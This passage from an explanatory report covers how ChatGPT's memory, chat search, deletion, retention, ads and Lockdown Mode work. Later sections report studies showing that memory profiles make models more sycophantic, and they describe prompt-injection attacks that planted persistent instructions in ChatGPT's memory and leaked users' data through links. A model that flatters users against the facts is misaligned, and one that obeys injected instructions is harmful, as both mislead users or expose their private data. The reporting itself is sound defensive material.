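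A locked chat can use what ChatGPT remembers from regular chats, but new messages in it don't affect regular chats. Tronco (2026) reported in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that ChatGPT can use those messages in other locked chats.

Locking a chat doesn't remove anything ChatGPT remembered from it earlier. If someone wrote about a divorce in March and locked the chat in October, ChatGPT could still bring up the divorce in a regular chat. If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, OpenAI may use the full conversation for regular memory, including the messages written while it was locked.

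If a user forgets the PIN, resetting it permanently deletes every locked chat and any memories stored only in those chats, and OpenAI's support staff can't recover them. A user who remembers the PIN can change it without deleting anything. Tronco also noted that an existing shared link to a locked chat keeps working until the user deletes the link, and that users can't lock temporary, archived or group chats.

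### What ChatGPT saves without a request

Deleting a chat would be enough if ChatGPT kept nothing else from it, but it often saves memories that the user never asked for.

According to its *Your year with ChatGPT FAQs*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 saved-memory entries, which suggest that this training often fails. The study's 80 participants, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained their ChatGPT data under European data protection law, and the researchers could trace entries for 65 of them.

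| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 2,050 entries |
|---|---|
| No explicit request from the user to save, change or forget something | 96% |
| Personal data as European law defines it, such as a name or economic details | 28% |
| Data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion | 7% |
| Psychological insights, such as desires, intentions, emotions or beliefs | 52% |

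Health was the most common of the specially protected categories, appearing in 61% of those 151 entries, or about 92. Some health information was saved for 35% of participants. The researchers found only 84 entries with an explicit request, so even if all of those requests were about health, ChatGPT would still have saved some health details without being asked.

These percentages are approximate. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. They used GPT-4o to label the contents. On a sample of 100 entries, people agreed with its labels for personal data only 73% of the time on average, compared with 93% for the psychological labels. The entries behind the 52% figure may also be less intimate than it suggests, because most of them recorded desires, which can be ordinary. Others were more revealing,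 including one about a fear of failure in career decisions.

Dash and colleagues studied only saved memories, which ChatGPT writes with a tool called "bio", so their figures don't measure how much sensitive information a search of old chats would find. A search would probably find more, since a full chat contains everything the user typed. The researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and concluded that saving a memory from every message would reveal still more about people.

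### Removing an illness from memory

Suppose the user with the chilli sauce recipe asks for a less acidic version in May 2026 and mentions having a stomach ulcer. ChatGPT suggests a new recipe and saves the memory "User has a stomach ulcer." In the autumn, the user wants ChatGPT to forget the ulcer.

| What the user does | The May chat | The saved memory | Can ChatGPT still mention the ulcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
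| Deletes only the chat | Disappears from the account at once | Stays | Yes, from the saved memory |
| Deletes only the saved memory | Stays | Goes | Yes, from the chat |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Stays | Stays | Yes, but it should do so less often |
| Turns off only reference chat history | Stays | Stays | Yes, from the saved memory |
| Turns memory off completely | Stays | OpenAI doesn't say that it goes | Not for personalisation while memory is off |
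| Deletes both the chat and the saved memory | Goes | Goes | Only if the ulcer appears somewhere else |

Deleting only the saved memory is less effective than it was before the January update, because ChatGPT could now find the May chat by searching for the answer to a question such as "Why did I change that sauce recipe?"

The memory summary page has a "Don't mention this again" option. OpenAI says it reduces future references but doesn't say it stops them. The option could help someone who is tired of hearing about an old job or a former partner. It doesn't delete the chat or any other source of the information, so it is a poor choice for someone worried about privacy.

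Turning memory off also leaves the chats in place, so the ulcer may return to ChatGPT's memory if the user turns memory back on. The "Delete and turn off memory" option on the summary page also deletes the remembered information shown there, but not past chats.

Users can't switch off every use of earlier chats. OpenAI states that turning off memory or personalisation does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". In these situations, OpenAI says, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations to respond more safely. The exception also covers temporary chats.

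To remove all record of the ulcer, the user has to find every place it's mentioned. If ChatGPT wrote "since you have an ulcer" in a July chat about curry, that chat contains the information too. An archived chat, a test result saved in the account's file library or an email in a connected Gmail account might also contain it. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't delete chats where ChatGPT already quoted the email.

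A sensible approach is to search for "ulcer" in the sidebar, delete the chats and files that mention it, and then delete the saved memory. If the user deleted the memory first, ChatGPT might pick the fact up again from a remaining chat. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates may not take effect immediately, so the user may want to ask ChatGPT a few days later what it remembers about their health. A temporary chat is a good place to ask, as long as the user selects "Personalized", because the question won't stay in the chat history.

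### How long OpenAI keeps the data

Most of OpenAI's retention periods last 30 days, but they start at different points and cover different things. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the rules for chats and files, and OpenAI's memory article gives the rules for memories.

| Data | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Regular and archived chats | Until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them |
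| Deleted chats | Scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Deleted saved memories | Possibly logs for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging |
| Information remembered from past chats, after the user turns off reference chat history | Scheduled for deletion within 30 days |
| Deleted projects, with their chats and the files stored only there | Removed within 30 days |
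| Files saved separately in the account's Library or Space | Kept when the user deletes the chat; the user has to delete them separately |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for more than 30 days in two cases. The first is when security or legal obligations require it. The second is when OpenAI had already separated the chat from the user's account and "de-identified" it, which means removing details that identify the user. Some of that text could be kept indefinitely.

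OpenAI says that neither ChatGPT nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat, even during the 30 days, so someone who wants to keep the sauce recipe would need to copy it before deleting the chat.

OpenAI warns that other companies may keep data from a temporary chat for more than 30 days. If the user opens a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) and it sends data to an outside service, that service's privacy policy applies.

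### The court order in The New York Times case

For part of 2025, a court order prevented OpenAI from following its usual deletion schedule. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI argued that users' chats might contain evidence. The court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, including chats users had deleted.

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers (Lightcap, 2025). The order did not cover Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

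The order therefore didn't let ChatGPT search deleted chats. If the user had deleted the April 2025 sauce chat that June, the chat would have disappeared from the account as usual. OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit but could not have used it to answer a question about vinegar.

OpenAI's obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025, so it no longer has to keep newly deleted chats indefinitely. In an update on 22 October, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI would still store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because The New York Times continued to demand it. Lightcap added that OpenAI would not hand over the data "at this time", and gave no date for deleting it. OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom under the order, but users elsewhere who deleted a chat between April and September 2025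 can't be sure that OpenAI has erased every copy.

### The opt-in for European users

ChatGPT may not be able to search some European users' old chats because they never turned on the "reference chat history" setting. When OpenAI introduced the feature to European Plus and Pro subscribers in May 2025, it required them to opt in. This applied in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

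OpenAI took a similar approach with Free users in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that users in those countries would see a prompt before the feature started. Elsewhere, OpenAI turned it on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled.

It is unclear whether European users still have to opt in. In October 2026, OpenAI's memory article had no separate instructions for Europe and said only that features and controls can vary by region. Someone who ignored the opt-in prompt in 2025 could still have reference chat history off. European users can check this under Settings > Personalization > Memory. If the setting is off, a failed search doesn't show how well ChatGPT recalls old chats.

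### Training and advertising

OpenAI can use the same chat to answer later questions, to train models and to choose advertisements. Each use has its own setting, and changing one does not change the others.

| Use | Accounts affected | Where to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in later chats | All plans, with differences between them | Settings > Personalization > Memory |
| Training models | Personal accounts; by default, not Business, Enterprise or Edu | Settings > Data controls > Improve the model for everyone |
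| Choosing ads | Free and Go | Settings > Ad controls |

Memory, which lets ChatGPT bring up past chats, has a separate setting from model training, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* confirms that OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them, in which case the account's training setting applies. That setting also applies to locked chats. For shared projects on personal accounts, OpenAI may train on the data only if the owner and every contributor have the training setting on.

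The newest use of past chats is in advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to some other countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memories can help determine which ads a Free or Go user sees if ad personalisation is on. For example, someone who asked for a chilli sauce recipe in spring might see an ad for hot sauce while planning a dinner in autumn. With ad personalisation off, ChatGPT still shows ads but bases them on the current chat and basic details such as general location.

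A separate switch called "Past chats and memory" lets users keep personalised ads but stop their old chats from influencing the ads. OpenAI says it does not give advertisers access to chats or memories, only overall figures such as the number of clicks. It shows no ads in temporary chats.

The default for ad personalisation may depend on the country. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before using their earlier activity to personalise ads, but did not name the countries. OpenAI does not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

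OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, so the May chat about the ulcer should not have one. But this rule only covers where ads appear, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a remembered illness could affect which ad appears beside a recipe. A Free or Go user who wants to prevent this can turn off "Past chats and memory" in the ad controls and leave memory on for answers.

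## How recalled chats can mislead or be exploited

Recalling an old chat can make ChatGPT's answer worse, even when it finds the right chat and reads it correctly. What the user said then may be outdated or irrelevant to the new question, or it may push the model towards telling the user what they want to hear. Old chats also contain personal information, which gives attackers a reason to target them.

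### When the old chat is out of date

The user with the stomach ulcer asked for a less acidic sauce in May 2026. Suppose the ulcer heals in September and the user never tells ChatGPT. When they ask for a pickle recipe in December, ChatGPT recalls the May chat and needlessly cuts the vinegar. OpenAI's background process updates some memories as time passes, but it can't infer from the date alone that an ulcer has healed.

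Models also struggle when the user does give them a clue that a memory is outdated. *STALE* (2026) tests this with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, in which new information implies that an old memory no longer holds. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always use the new fact in their answers. They were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact, such as "Which pickles are safe for my ulcer?" after the ulcer had healed. They also had trouble when one change made several memories outdated, as when the healed ulcer also removes the reason for avoiding coffee.

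The researchers got much better results from a system that resolves such conflicts when it saves a memory. Chat search reads old text only when a question comes up, so the model has to detect the conflict while answering.

### When the old chat is irrelevant

In spring 2025, Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large background sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

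Irrelevant memories can also cause errors that are harder to spot than an unwanted sign. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on standard tests of school maths, common sense and general knowledge. Some models worked the user's background or mood into explanations that needed neither, and others turned factual answers into personal advice. The profiles affected OpenAI's models comparatively little and Google's Gemini models more.

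Recalled chats can mislead partly because memory systems retrieve too much. The systems in *OP-Bench* (2026) retrieved memories that had nothing to do with the question. A filter can help. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues had a model reason about which preferences mattered for a request. This fixed 80% of the bad cases they had seen in an unnamed large commercial assistant.

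### When memory makes the model agree

Suppose a user once told ChatGPT that vinegar makes any sauce safe to keep in a cupboard. Months later, they ask how long a fresh mango sauce will keep at room temperature. The correct answer doesn't depend on what the user believes, but if the model retrieves the earlier chat, its answer may agree with that belief. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy.

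On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, that may each have contributed. OpenAI also said, without giving figures, that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

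Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect with real chat histories. They had 38 US students use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for about two weeks, producing an average of 90 queries and 34,416 tokens per student. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

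Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chats, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
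| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated chats with no personal details also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the effect may come just from having more text in the context window.

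The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models the students' chats made no significant difference overall. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average effect in a larger test, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to invite agreement, and counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

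| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | +2.42 |

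The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Its effect was weaker when a long conversation separated it from the question. ChatGPT's notes on the user come before the first message of a new chat, so this result suggests that their influence is greatest early in the chat.

The two studies got different results on whether impersonal text increases agreement. They used different filler text, models and kinds of question, so both results could be right for their own settings. Both studies found that a profile of the user usually makes models more agreeable and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

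### Why one benchmark's failure rates are so high

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported far higher figures for 18 models in *PersistBench*. They placed invented memories in a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's, then asked 200 questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs and 200 for which some of the memories were irrelevant. The median failure rate was 97.8% on the first set, which tested for sycophancy, and 53% on the second.

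These figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in normal use, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts at every question and counted the question as failed if any attempt was bad. Still, failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories or swapped in memories from other questions, so the memories did cause many of the failures.

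GPT-5.2, which ChatGPT was using when the January update came out, had the lowest failure rates of the 18 models, at 59% for sycophancy and 4% for irrelevant memories. The rate for single replies must be lower than 59%, unless the same questions failed every time. If p is the chance that one reply fails, and p is the same for every question, then:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.59, so p ≈ 0.26

The true share of bad replies on these questions was therefore probably between 26% and 59%. GPT-5.2 also failed to make full use of helpful memories on 23 of another 100 questions, compared with 2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

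### Effects on reasoning and learning

Memory can change how a model reasons even when its answer reads well. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models details such as a user's age, occupation or disability before asking open-ended questions. The models' reasoning differed by a medium to large amount from their reasoning on the same questions without memory. Because these questions have no single right answer, the result doesn't show that the reasoning got worse.

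*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence of harm. Learners simulated by a language model picked up facts less accurately from a personalised model than from an ordinary one, though real people might check a surprising claim or ignore it.

### What this means for chat search

None of these studies tested ChatGPT's search of past chats, and Jain and colleagues could not test commercial memory features. The profiles in the studies are more like ChatGPT's background notes than its search.

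Pulipaka and colleagues came closest to testing a search by showing models only the memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. Raising the required cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6 cut the average failure rate from 50% to 0% for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, the failure rate fell to 31% for irrelevant memories but hardly changed for sycophancy.

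A selective search could therefore do less of this kind of harm than a profile that is always present, but it would miss more of what the user needs. The risk also depends on the request. Someone who asks for last year's sauce recipe wants the old chat to determine the answer, while someone who asks whether they were right in an argument may be better off if ChatGPT has no access to their earlier complaints.

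### Willison's objection

In May 2025, Willison objected to the new memory because it took away his control over what the model reads. He argued that prompting a model well mostly means controlling its context. With saved memories, he could read the list and delete entries. The new memory added notes to his chats without his permission, and he did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work.

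The notes also spoiled an experiment in which Willison asked ChatGPT to guess where a photo was taken. He realised that it could get his location, Half Moon Bay, from his earlier chats, and had to start again. Johann Rehberger also pointed out in Embrace The Red that two people may be unable to reproduce each other's results because their chat histories differ.

OpenAI argues for continuity with the example of a user planning a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a standard tourist itinerary, while with memory it plans around wildlife photography, puts good air conditioning first when discussing hotels, and warns that the user may find the food halls cramped. The user would otherwise have to think of all these preferences and type them in again to get the same answer. OpenAI chose the example to show memory at its best, but Willison also accepted that information from past chats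 is clearly useful in some situations.

OpenAI has since addressed part of the objection. Source links and the memory summary let users see some of what ChatGPT used and correct it. Project-only memory, released in August 2025, lets them keep one subject separate from the rest, and Willison noted at the time that it was exactly what he had asked for. An unpersonalised temporary chat would suit his photo experiment.

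In a regular chat, however, ChatGPT still selects what to recall, and the user finds out only afterwards. A source link might have explained why the Half Moon Bay sign appeared in the picture, but it would not have prevented it. Archiving, another control Willison described in 2025, now looks unreliable. He understood that archiving a chat would stop it from influencing others, but ChatGPT can probably search archived chats.

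The remaining objection matters most to researchers, testers and others who need to know exactly what the model was given. The January search is less of a problem than the notes for someone looking for an old recipe, because that user has asked ChatGPT to look through past chats.

### How an attacker could misuse memory

A language model processes the user's request and any web page, file or email as text in the same context window, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that outside material, and the model follows them.

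One danger of memory is that a prompt injection may get ChatGPT to save something false, such as a note that the user has no allergies. That false memory can affect later conversations, whereas an ordinary injection might affect only one.

The second danger is that ChatGPT may leak private information about the user. This requires access to that information, text from an untrusted source, and a way to send data out, such as opening a web address that contains the data. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

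In May 2025, security researcher Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red that an attacker could still make ChatGPT save memories without the user's consent. Rehberger could also affect the notes on recent chats, but only in a very limited way.

In November 2025, the security company Tenable disclosed seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques affecting ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* describes how the researchers planted instructions on web pages, including in a comment section. ChatGPT read such pages through a separate browsing model that had no access to the user's memories, presumably to limit the damage, but that model could pass the instructions on to ChatGPT in its findings. The researchers then extracted saved memories and chat history through links that OpenAI's safety check wrongly allowed. They also planted an instruction in ChatGPT's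 memory to keep leaking data.

The security company Radware found another attack, which it called ZombieAgent. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, its malicious instructions could arrive in an email or a file. If the user asked ChatGPT to read the email, ChatGPT could send data to an outsider before the user saw the contents. One version stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory so that it would persist.

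| Case | Part of memory involved | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, May 2025 | Saved memories; chat history to a very limited extent | The saved-memory attack still worked when he wrote |
| Tenable, November 2025 | Saved memories and chat history | Fixed some of the flaws; some attacks still worked against GPT-5 |
| Radware's ZombieAgent | Stored memory, probably saved memories | Fixed on 16 December 2025, according to Radware |

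All three cases predate the January 2026 search tool, so they provide no direct evidence about its security. In principle, the tool could make a successful injection more damaging, because a search might bring up a passport number from years ago that ChatGPT's notes had left out. An old chat could also contain a web page with hidden instructions, which the model would read again if a search retrieved the chat. Both risks are inferences from how such systems generally work.

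### What Lockdown Mode protects

OpenAI's main optional defence is Lockdown Mode, which makes it harder for data to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for Enterprise, Edu and two other plans for organisations. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-managed Business accounts.

Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT doesn't contact live sites. It turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits the images it can show in answers. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to connected services. These limits apply even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, so if an injection causes ChatGPT to try to send out a user's address, the software should still block the request.

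Willison (2026) wrote that the feature looked "really good". It addresses the last part of the trifecta, the route by which data can leave. Software can block that route more reliably than a model can detect every hidden instruction.

Lockdown Mode gives much less protection against false memories. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that the setting doesn't change memory, and that instructions hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still affect an answer. An injection could presumably still plant a false memory with the setting on. Data could also still leak through apps that remain enabled or newly discovered techniques.

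When the mode reached personal accounts, OpenAI wrote on its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", as The Decoder reported. By early December 2026, OpenAI had changed the description to "a known security risk". It still recommends the mode only for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. Users can turn it on under Settings > Security and switch it off for a single chat when they need live browsing.

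Users who suspect that ChatGPT has read something malicious should also check its memory. A planted entry would normally appear in the list of saved memories, where they can delete it. It could be harder to find on accounts with the newer form of memory, because the memory summary doesn't show everything ChatGPT has stored.
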